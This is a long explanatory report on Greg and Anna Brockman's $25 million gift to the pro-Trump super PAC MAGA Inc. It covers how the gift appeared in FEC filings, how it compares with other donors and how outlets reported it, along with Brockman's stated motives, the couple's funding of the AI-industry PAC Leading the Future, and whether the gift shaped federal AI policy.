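# Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million donation to MAGA Inc.

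## What did the Brockmans give, and what do the filings show?

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In September 2025 he and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Donald Trump. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The public learned of the Brockmans' gift from a report MAGA Inc. filed with the FEC on 1 January 2026.

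Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million, according to Market Realist, which cites federal campaign finance records. The date of receipt, 12 September, comes from a news story on the filing that an aggregator quotes in Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*. Most coverage gives only the month, so the exact day depends on that one story's reading of the filing.

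MAGA Inc. is a hybrid PAC, a committee that runs two accounts. According to *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, a PaidForPolitics profile drawn from FEC data, one account is limited and can give to campaigns, while the other is unlimited and pays for independent advertising. Donors' money has gone into the unlimited account. In its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) for the first half of that year, MAGA Inc. entered zero under contributions and put all $176.9 million under "Other Federal Receipts", with the note "non-contribution" beside each donor. The note is only a bookkeeping term for money that the committee may not pass on to candidates.

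### Why a September gift surfaced in January

In a year without regular federal elections, committees that do not file monthly report only twice, by 31 July for the first half and by 31 January for the second. MAGA Inc. followed that schedule in 2025. It filed its mid-year report on 31 July, six weeks before the Brockmans' money arrived, so it would not normally have had to name them until the end of January 2026.

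A special election on 2 December, held to fill the House seat Mark Green had vacated in Tennessee's 7th district, brought the date forward. Under the FEC's *Filing Dates for the Tennessee Special Election in the 7th Congressional District* (2025), a committee that does not file monthly owes extra reports if it spends previously undisclosed money on such a race. For the December vote, the pre-general report covered activity up to 12 November and was due on 20 November, and the post-general report covered activity up to 22 December and was due on 1 January.

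In November, MAGA Inc. spent a little over $15,000 on phone calls for Matt Van Epps, the Republican candidate in a Tennessee special election. NBC News' *Trump super PAC jumps into deep-red Tennessee special election* reported the amount and called it the committee's first spending on any race in Trump's second term. MAGA Inc. later spent more on the race, and Van Epps won.

MAGA Inc. almost certainly disclosed the gift in its Tennessee post-general report. The disclosure covered 1 July to 22 December, as Schouten (2026) wrote for CNN in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, and no other report on the calendar closes on 22 December. A reporting period always begins the day after the last report closed, according to the FEC's *Special election report notice*, and MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report closed on 30 June. The committee therefore filed nothing in between, presumably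 because it first spent money on the Tennessee race after the period covered by the pre-general report had ended.

The gift was therefore disclosed 111 days after it was made, and the reporting calendar accounts for the whole delay. The FEC had published the 1 January deadline on 4 August, more than a month before the gift, and it does not move deadlines for holidays, so the New Year's Day filing is not evidence of an attempt to bury the news. If anything, the Tennessee special election made the gift public up to 30 days sooner. The gift stayed out of sight through the autumn because MAGA Inc. was filing twice a year. On the monthly schedule it followed in 2026, a gift made on 12 September would have appeared by 20 October.

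### A quarter of the money, or a twelfth

MAGA Inc. raised about $102 million in the period the January report covered. The Brockmans' $25 million was 24.5 percent of that, which most readers saw reported as nearly a quarter.

The share was much smaller over all of 2025. The committee raised more than $289 million that year, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, and $25 million is a little under 9 percent of that. The annual total is consistent with the filings, which show $176.9 million raised in the first half and $102 million in the next period, or about $279 million together. The other $10 million or so arrived in the last nine days of December. Cash on hand grew by about the same amount, from the more than $294 million Schouten reported as of 22 December to the $304.4 million that MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for February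 gives for the start of 2026.

Whether Brockman was the "largest donor" depends on the period and on whether a married couple counts as one donor. Fox News called his $25 million the largest contribution of the second half of 2025. That is correct if the couple counts as one donor, because Foris DAX, the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, gave $20 million in those months and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov gave $11 million. Foris DAX was the largest donor even in that period if the spouses are counted separately.

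Foris DAX gave the most over the full year on either count, because it had already given $10 million in the first half, when MAGA Inc. listed no gift from either Brockman. The table below combines the committee's mid-year figures with those in *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that favours tighter limits on political money.

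| Donor | Given to MAGA Inc. in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Foris DAX | $30 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman, together | $25 million |
| Energy Transfer (a pipeline company) and its head, Kelcy Warren, together | $25 million |
| Securing American Greatness (a pro-Trump group that does not disclose its donors) | more than $21 million |
| Jeff Yass (an investor and longtime Republican donor) | $16 million |
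| Greg Brockman alone | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman alone | $12.5 million |
| Kelcy Warren alone | $12.5 million |
| Energy Transfer alone | $12.5 million |

It is reasonable to count the couple as one donor. They gave equal sums in the same month, and when NOTUS asked about the money, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a single post by Greg Brockman that covered them both. But Warren and the company he runs should then also count as one donor, which ties the two pairs for second place. Greg Brockman himself gave $3.5 million less than Yass, so it is wrong to conclude that he gave more by comparing the couple's joint total with Yass's personal one.

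The gift was large even for MAGA Inc., which relies on large donations. The Brennan Center calculated that 96 percent of the money the committee had raised since the 2024 election came from donors of $1 million or more, and 62 percent from donors of at least $5 million. Other donors also had a stake in AI. In the first half of 2025, MAGA Inc. received $3 million from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, $1 million from the chipmaker AMD, and $5 million from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Together, these three gave about a third as much as the Brockmans.

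### How news outlets reported the gift

Most early stories credited all $25 million to Greg Brockman, including Schouten's for CNN, a Fox News story, Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), and Singh's *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* (2026) for Reuters. Later analyses were more careful. The Brennan Center and NOTUS described a gift from the couple, and Market Realist reported that each spouse gave half.

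The early stories may have credited Greg Brockman with the whole $25 million because of how MAGA Inc. recorded it. In June 2025 the committee recorded $5 million from Jeffrey Sprecher, the head of the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, and then subtracted $2.5 million from his name with the note "spousal reattribution". A reporter who saw only the first entry would have credited him with the full $5 million. If the committee entered the Brockmans' money the same way, the early stories could reflect the same honest mistake. It is equally possible that reporters added the couple's two halves together and attributed the total to Greg, the better-known of the two.

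Some coverage also contained smaller errors. The Independent's *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m* divided the gift correctly but called Brockman the CEO of OpenAI, a position Altman holds. Singh wrote that three donors (Brockman, Foris DAX and Sokolov) supplied "nearly half" of the $102 million. Their gifts add up to $56 million, or 55 percent, so Bloomberg Law's "more than half" is correct.

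A more serious mistake is to treat the money as OpenAI's. NOTUS comes close to this when it counts OpenAI among the "new megadonors" in a sentence about who had answered its questions, although the same article attributes the gift to the couple. The records that Market Realist cites name two individuals, not the company, as the donors. This distinction matters for judging QuitGPT, a campaign begun in early 2026 that asks people to cancel ChatGPT over OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration. Brockman is still OpenAI's president, and a reader may reasonably think that his interests and the company's overlap, but showing that this motivated the gift would require evidence beyond the donors' names.

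### The Brockmans' earlier donations

Neither Greg nor Anna Brockman had previously made a federal donation close to the size of their gift to MAGA Inc. NOTUS found that Greg's largest federal contribution before September 2025 was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in September 2016. His half of the MAGA Inc. gift was more than 4,600 times as large. NOTUS also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the giving surprised some people close to him.

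Some accounts put his donations to Clinton at $5,400 instead. The two figures probably describe the same giving. In 2016 federal law let one person give a candidate $2,700 for the primary and another $2,700 for the general election, for a total of $5,400, while NOTUS reports only the largest single contribution. By either figure, his known presidential giving before 2025 went to a Democrat and totaled a few thousand dollars.

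The couple gave $50 million that autumn, half to MAGA Inc. and half to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates favourable to the AI industry.

About a dozen of the donors who gave MAGA Inc. at least $1 million in late 2024 and 2025 had never given as much to any other federal political cause, according to the report that Market Realist summarises. They included Brockman, Alexander Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, and Jerry Jones, who owns the Dallas Cowboys football team. The Brockmans' lack of a political record was therefore not unusual among the committee's large donors, though their $25 million gift was unusually large. Karp, for instance, gave $1 million.

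### What MAGA Inc. did with its money

By early February 2026, MAGA Inc.'s only election spending was $1.7 million on the Tennessee race, according to the Brennan Center. The committee kept raising money through the spring and summer. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for July lists $111.6 million raised since January, $12.5 million spent, and $403.5 million in the bank.

The Washington Examiner's *MAGA Inc. sends $10 million to back Paxton in Texas* reports that the committee did not make its first major purchase in a competitive general-election race until September, after weeks of appeals from impatient Republicans. The money supported Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. PaidForPolitics counts $44.1 million in direct spending by MAGA Inc. on House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle. Most of it went to the Texas race, with $30.1 million spent on attacking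 Paxton's Democratic opponent, James Talarico, and $7.5 million on supporting Paxton. Talarico won. Of the committee's direct general-election spending in races with a declared winner, 1 percent favoured the winning side.

MAGA Inc. transferred far more money to other committees. EconoTimes' *Trump-Aligned MAGA Inc. Had Less Than $3.5 Million After Midterm Spending* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that $265 million went to No Going Back PAC and $61.5 million to Safety & Affordability PAC. These two transfers made up more than two thirds of everything MAGA Inc. paid out in 2026. To find out which advertisements MAGA Inc.'s donors ultimately paid for, a reader would have to look mainly in those two committees' reports.

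MAGA Inc. paid out $170.7 million between 15 October and 23 November, according to its last filing of the year, the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). That brought its spending for the year to $471.2 million and left it with $3.5 million. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that most of the $170.7 million was spent in the final stretch before the vote. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), contrasted the spending with "landslide Republican losses in the midterms".

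MAGA Inc. took in about $459 million over 2025 and 2026 and has almost none of it left. No one can trace particular dollars through a pooled account, but the group has in effect spent the Brockmans' $25 million, a little over 5 percent of the two-year total, along with everyone else's money.

MAGA Inc.'s filings show no second gift on the same scale in the months that are easiest to check. The committee listed one corporate donor and some bank interest for February 2026, and two companies and bank interest in its July report. It raised only about $6.6 million in January and just under $10 million from 15 October to 23 November, so neither total could include another $12.5 million from either spouse. Any second gift would have to have come between March and June, when the committee raised about $100 million, or between the start of August and 14 October, when it raised about $49 million. PaidForPolitics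 names Foris DAX and Miriam Adelson, the widow of the casino owner Sheldon Adelson, as the committee's biggest donors, which makes a second Brockman gift of that size less likely but does not rule it out.

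## Why did Brockman say he gave, and what are his views on AI regulation?

Brockman first explained the couple's political giving on 31 December 2025, the day before MAGA Inc. filed the report that made the gift public. He wrote on X that he and Anna had "started getting involved politically, including through political contributions" that year. He said the money reflected support for policies that "advance American innovation" and for "constructive dialogue" between government and the technology sector. The quotation comes from a Verge article that techyes' *Openai president greg brockman trump super pac* reproduces.

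He named no committee or amount in that sentence. Someone who read it on New Year's Eve would have learned that the Brockmans had become donors, but not that half of what they gave had gone to a committee supporting Trump. He may have posted it to explain the gift before reporters found it, though that is a guess from the dates.

He gave a fuller account to WIRED in February 2026. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, he presented himself as an apolitical founder who wants AI to help humanity. "Getting that right and making that benefit everyone, that's the most important thing," he said. Attack of the Fanboy's report on the interview quotes him calling the mission "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures".

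He also had a more practical reason. He said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. Polling partly supports this. In a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Gizmodo, 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned about it. The survey shows that AI was unpopular, but a single poll cannot show that it was becoming more so.

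Leading the Future received the couple's other $25 million. In May 2026 Brockman said in an interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He had also said that he gave to the group in a personal capacity. His reservation was only about Leading the Future, so it is not evidence that he regretted the gift to MAGA Inc.

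### Anna Brockman's part

Anna Brockman gave half of the MAGA Inc. money in her own name, and her husband's New Year's Eve post described their move into politics as a joint one. *How Greg and Anna Brockman Became MAGA Megadonors*, published in The Information, likewise describes a couple who had avoided publicity until they decided to seek a place in national politics. In the autumn of 2025, they attended three White House dinners, including a state dinner for the Saudi crown prince.

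Greg wrote the post and gave the interviews, so the public knows Anna's reasons mainly through him. Her $12.5 million should still be treated as her own donation, and his remarks about OpenAI's mission may not all describe her motive.

### Leading the Future

The couple's other large gift, to Leading the Future, fits Brockman's explanation more easily. The group launched in August 2025 as a planned $100 million network, backed mainly by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the group would support friendly Democrats and Republicans in national and state politics, and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Its founders promised to fight policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Fortune expected the group to follow the line of David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency,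 who favoured light regulation of private industry.

The network's super PAC passes money to affiliated committees, and gave $10 million each to Think Big PAC and American Mission PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter AI regulation and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money.

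Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, according to the Brennan Center, and the Brockmans pledged the same amount. Each pair paid $25 million in 2025, the group's first year. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Leading the Future raised $50.8 million that year, so the four donors supplied about 98 percent of the total and the Brockmans alone about 49 percent. Andreessen and Horowitz paid their remaining $25 million in February 2026, but the Brockmans have not paid theirs.

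According to Citation Needed, Greg Brockman gave to Leading the Future in September, the same month the couple gave to MAGA Inc. The timing suggests a single decision to enter politics. The couple pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, though some accounts, including The Information's, say they gave that amount.

Andreessen and Horowitz had used a similar method before. The Brennan Center found that in the previous election cycle they gave $70 million to super PACs that supported the cryptocurrency industry. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance rules, argues that AI donors are copying the crypto industry, which spent heavily on elections and lobbying to resist strong regulation.

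### Three positions on AI regulation

Much of the argument over Leading the Future concerns federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The group's supporters want one national framework because they think separate state rules would raise companies' compliance costs and weaken the United States against its competitors (Political Bytes, 2026). Critics describe this plan as an effort to stop regulation. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) wrote that the industry's super PACs were spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

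A national framework could impose demanding safety rules everywhere, or it could cancel the state laws and put little in their place. A donor who supports "one national standard" has not said which he wants. Axios describes the backers of Leading the Future as pushing for rapid development and lighter regulation, which is closer to the second approach.

OpenAI now takes a different position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He wrote that states should keep passing their own laws until Congress acts, and he endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots used by young people, and screening for synthetic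 genes. He argued that if states settle on similar rules, Congress can later write them into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". He did not say whether the federal law should then override stricter state laws.

That statement dates from September 2026, a year after the Brockmans gave, and OpenAI's earlier position was closer to Leading the Future's. OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about "harmonized regulation", asking the state to align its rules with federal and global standards and to avoid duplicating them. The Verge article lists OpenAI among the companies that lobbied against the AI transparency bill Newsom signed in September 2025. Lehane now says OpenAI has supported that law, SB 53, and he acknowledges that the company is backing some bills it had previously declined to endorse. In September 2025, Brockman was therefore not funding a group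 at odds with his company's policy, and the two diverged only later, as OpenAI changed its position.

Brockman himself has said much less. His clearest recent answer came in July 2026, when Shontell (2026) asked him in *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup* about a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted an AI oversight organisation modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brockman called the idea "quite good" and thought something like it could balance innovation and safety. He said "a vacuum slows everyone down", because companies cannot make good decisions if they do not know the rules or whom to ask about them.

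This is support for oversight, and potentially for enforceable oversight, since a stockbroker cannot ignore FINRA. But Brockman did not say whether membership should be compulsory or what should happen to state laws. He has said very little in public about preemption, the policy most closely tied to his political money.

His older statements put more weight on risk. In a 2019 blog post, he and a co-author wrote that it was "important to address AGI's safety and policy risks before it is created". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wants Frontier AI regulation*, he told French president Emmanuel Macron in the GPT-4 period that safety and regulation mattered, and called for regulating the most advanced systems without slowing open-source work. By 2025, The Verge noted, he was praising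 a "growth-focused mindset". His emphasis has changed, but his answer to Shontell suggests that he did not give up on regulation entirely.

| | Federal rules | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Likes the idea of a FINRA-style oversight body | Has said very little |
| Leading the Future | Wants a single national framework and lighter regulation | Opposes separate state rules |
| OpenAI, since September 2026 | Wants mandatory safety requirements for the leading laboratories | Supports them until Congress acts |

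### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where six firms agreed to a safety accord. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Brockman among the executives at the meeting. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) and *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, later reported that he signed the accord. Both contrast his signature with his donations, so they may draw on the same original report. He probably signed on OpenAI's behalf.

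The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the audits are to be both internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The Taiwanese article adds a promise to prevent AI from gaining unintended access to computer systems.

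Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Brockman seems to have been comfortable with these terms. He spoke in favour of industry self-policing at the White House lunch, according to CEOInterviews.AI's *Greg Brockman*, an AI-assisted profile based on interview transcripts.

Brockman signed up to AI safeguards and also funded a group that resists state AI rules. A person can consistently want companies to accept audits and want national rules instead of state ones, though the Business Index presents the signature and the money as a contradiction. The accord fits less well with OpenAI's own policy, since Lehane had written 20 days earlier that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

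### Does support for AI explain the gift to MAGA Inc.?

Brockman's explanation fits the gift to Leading the Future well. The group chooses candidates by their attitude to AI, works with both parties, and has a nonprofit arm that campaigns on the issue itself. That makes it an obvious choice for a donor who worries that the public is turning against AI and wants more politicians to support the technology.

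The donation to MAGA Inc. is harder to explain as support for AI, because the committee chooses races to help Trump and his party. Bloomberg Law described its fundraising as a way to keep Congress under Republican control. The Brockmans' money could have helped Leading the Future support a Democrat who favoured AI while also helping MAGA Inc. attack the same candidate. It is also unclear how a pro-Trump committee would make AI more popular. Gizmodo cites a poll from the week of the WIRED interview in which 36 percent of Americans approved of Trump's performance, and tying AI to an unpopular president could reduce support for it among people who don't approve of him.

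Brockman's best defence is that Trump was already in office, while Leading the Future could at most help elect legislators who would take their seats in 2027. Trump could sign or veto any law on preemption, and he directed the federal agencies, which he ordered in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. If Brockman thought the next few years would decide how AI develops, it made sense to support the person who would hold the most power during them. His record fits this explanation better than a conversion to Republican politics, since he had given very little before 2025 and his best-known donation went to Hillary Clinton.

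The defence works only if the gift could change what Trump did, and it was unlikely to do that through elections. MAGA Inc. already had far more money than it was spending, so another $25 million made little difference to what it could afford. By comparison, the same sum was about half of Leading the Future's income for the year. More plausibly, the gift to MAGA Inc. earned goodwill, because Trump knew who his large donors were and was readier to listen to them.

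Critics give a similar but harsher account of Brockman's motives. An editor at The Information who worked on the profile of the couple wrote that the donations "mostly seem like an opportunistic bid to win favor" with Trump. This is one informed person's opinion, and it is largely compatible with Brockman's account. He could have sought Trump's favour because he believed that it would help AI and that AI would help everyone. He and his critics disagree about whom he meant to benefit.

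Brockman's position at OpenAI gives reason to suspect that the company's interests played some part in the donation. A November 2025 profile in Fortune described him as leading its enormous data-centre programme and turning Sam Altman's vision into "hardware, investment, and political capital". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026) reported that he disclosed in court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion. A 0.1% rise in OpenAI's value would therefore add about $30 million to his stake, more than the couple gave MAGA Inc. But he could also easily afford to give $25 million out of conviction, so the size of his fortune does not establish his motive.

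A donation to a general committee like MAGA Inc. also supports causes other than AI. Before publishing its interview, WIRED asked Brockman about Renee Good and Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had killed in Minnesota in January 2026 during Trump's immigration crackdown. He declined to comment directly and replied that AI is "a uniting technology" that "can be so much bigger than what divides us today". His answer is consistent with his claim that he cares about one issue, but it does not address the objection that donors to MAGA Inc. cannot limit their support for Trump to AI.

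## Does the timing show that the gift influenced AI policy?

The timing does not show that the gift influenced AI policy. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, 90 days after MAGA Inc. received the Brockmans' $25 million, but his administration had been moving against those laws since at least July. The gift may still have earned the couple goodwill that affected decisions nobody outside the White House saw, but the dates can neither confirm that nor rule it out.

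| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump repeals President Biden's main order on AI |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 4 September 2025 | Greg Brockman attends Trump's White House dinner for technology executives |
| 12 September 2025 | MAGA Inc. receives the Brockmans' money |
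| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws |
| May 2026 | Trump drops a planned order on government review of new AI models |
| June 2026 | AI executives complain about new federal restrictions |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department tightens its export rules for AI chips |

### Federal AI policy before the gift

A more hands-off policy was likely to follow Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*. Trump had called Biden's AI rules heavy-handed and had already chosen David Sacks to advise him on AI. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That view was common among Trump's officials at the time, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

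That spring, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill that Trump backed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The attempt failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). The Senate then voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium.

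Three weeks later the White House returned to the subject in its AI Action Plan, which included steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The White House also promised faster permits and looser environmental rules for data centres (Fortune, 2025). Brockman leads OpenAI's data-centre programme, so the administration gave him something valuable seven weeks before the donation.

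### The Brockmans at the White House

Greg Brockman had access to Trump before he donated. He was a guest at the White House on 21 January 2025, when Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project led by OpenAI and two other companies, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026). He returned with Sam Altman for the September dinner, where he thanked Trump and said that "this administration has really embraced AI". The dinner was probably one of three that the couple attended at the White House that autumn, so Anna Brockman is likely to have been there too. MAGA Inc. received the money eight days after the dinner.

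Revolving Door Project says about fifty American executives attended the Saudi dinner in November. It also says Greg Brockman reportedly travelled to Japan with Trump that month, although Trump's trip there was in late October. Its profile mentions no visit to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* lists the heads of Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta among the executives who dined there before the inauguration, but not Brockman.

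### What the December order can and cannot do

The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers too burdensome. Agencies can then withhold some federal money, including broadband grants, from states with laws on that list. The order also directs Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. It was signed on 11 December, though *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) gives the date as 13 December.

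Trump needed a bill because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Under the US Constitution, federal statutes override state law, and so do regulations that an agency makes with authority from Congress. An executive order binds only the agencies that answer to the president. A state AI law therefore stays in force until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state repeals it. The order gives the Justice Department no new grounds for challenging a state law, so to win in court the department still has to show that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states.

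Political pressure can stop a state AI bill without a court ruling. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced a bill in 2026 that would have required leading AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. A committee passed it unanimously, and then "the White House killed it", according to The Next Web (2026).

Congress had rejected preemption of state AI laws twice by April 2026, The Next Web reported. The framework the White House sent to Congress was milder than much of the coverage suggested. According to *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, five of the framework's seven parts called for new federal action, and states would have kept their powers over child protection, consumer fraud and their own use of AI. But states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop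 the most advanced systems, which mattered most to the AI industry.

By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a preemption law, so if the Brockmans donated to get one, they had not succeeded. States had kept legislating, and by September OpenAI itself was endorsing some of their bills.

### The case for influence

Critics usually treat the gift as part of a larger pattern of spending. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies began courting the incoming administration in late 2024 and that their spending brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. Public Citizen lists the December order among the "favors" that technology companies won. Revolving Door Project credits Brockman himself with an "essential role" in the administration's efforts to preempt state laws, but identifies nothing he did on preemption beyond giving money and attending events.

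The suspicion that the gift influenced AI policy is reasonable. Trump cannot run for president again, and MAGA Inc. had no public plan for its money when the Brockmans gave. According to the Brennan Center, Meredith O'Rourke, who leads fundraising for his White House ballroom, reportedly tells him who has donated. Trump has also said of MAGA Inc.'s funds, "This is my money that I control". *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) quotes this remark alongside the law that forbids such control. Three months after the gift, Trump issued an order that put in place part of an AI policy the Senate had refused to pass into law.

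Other donors' experiences strengthen the suspicion. Crosby and Sims, in the newsletter Popular Information, describe a series of gifts made shortly before or after favourable federal decisions. The tobacco company Reynolds American gave MAGA Inc. $5 million, and two days later its executives met Trump and complained about a ban on fruit-flavoured vapes. Trump called the head of the Food and Drug Administration during the meeting, and within a week companies could sell them. Crypto.com's parent company gave $5 million, and 25 days later a federal regulator sided with the exchange in a lawsuit. Crosby and Sims acknowledge that correlation is not causation, and the Brockmans are not among their first seven examples.

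The evidence of influence is much weaker for the Brockmans than for Reynolds. Reynolds executives made a specific request at a meeting, and Trump called the official responsible. Nobody has published a record of a request from Brockman or of a conversation about the order. The order also helped every AI company, including those whose leaders gave MAGA Inc. nothing.

The Brennan Center lists the Brockmans among donors who "stand to benefit" from Trump's policies. It does not include them in its separate list of donors who received an individual benefit, such as an ambassadorship or a pardon for a relative.

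OpenAI later got a Pentagon deal that its competitors did not. Public Citizen recounts that in the opening days of the US war with Iran, Altman made a "rushed" deal for the Pentagon to use the company's technology. But the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic, which refused to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute is enough to explain OpenAI's opening without the donation, which was made months earlier.

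### The Lever's investigation

The most specific allegation involving the Brockmans' gift comes from The Lever, an investigative news outlet. In September 2026 its reporter Freddy Brewster linked technology money to the end of a Commerce Department rule, according to Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026). The rule, which the Biden administration proposed in September 2024, would have required AI companies to report regularly to the government on their most advanced work. Officials had said it was needed to prevent "dangerous accidents".

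Brewster set the rule's history beside a list of gifts to MAGA Inc. in 2025:

- $5 million from Tools for Humanity in January
- $9 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in March
- $5 million from Elon Musk in June
- $25 million from the Brockmans in September

These donations total $44 million, and the Brockmans gave more than half of it. The administration formally withdrew the rule less than three months after their gift. Brewster also cites documents about a pressure campaign by AI companies.

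This evidence shows that the industry wanted the rule gone and that its leaders gave Trump's committee a lot of money, but not that the Brockmans' gift caused officials to drop the rule. The rule's future was in doubt long before September. On 24 January 2025, four days after Trump repealed the Biden order behind it, the law firm Mintz (2025) warned that his advisers might never finalise it. Officials left it unfinished all year and formally abandoned it in December. The Lever's broader claim, that industry money and lobbying together helped to end the rule, is more plausible, because some of that money arrived before or just after the inauguration.

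### Other explanations for the timing

The administration was so active on AI that almost any large gift in 2025 would have come shortly before something the industry liked. A gift in early January would have preceded the repeal of Biden's order, and one in June the Action Plan. A three-month gap is therefore weak evidence of influence, especially when the later decision continues an earlier policy. The December order relied partly on withholding federal money from states, as the Action Plan had proposed in July. Congress's refusal to act is also enough to explain why Trump turned to an order.

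The gift may have made the White House push harder or sooner than it otherwise would have, but the Brockmans were only one source of pressure. Sacks wanted light regulation for his own reasons, and Andreessen and Horowitz had been giving to Trump's side since 2024. OpenAI spent $5 million on lobbying from 2023 to 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project. Even if the industry changed the policy, it would be hard to say how much of the change was due to the Brockmans.

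The couple's giving may also have angered the White House as much as it pleased it. According to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, NBC News reported in October 2025 that officials there were unhappy about AI donations to Leading the Future, the bipartisan group that received the Brockmans' other $25 million.

### When policy turned against the industry

Federal policy became less friendly to AI companies in 2026. Officials drafted an order under which the companies would give the government access to new models up to 90 days before release. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, warned that this could let officials favor some companies over others. Trump dropped the plan in May after technology billionaires objected (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Fortune).

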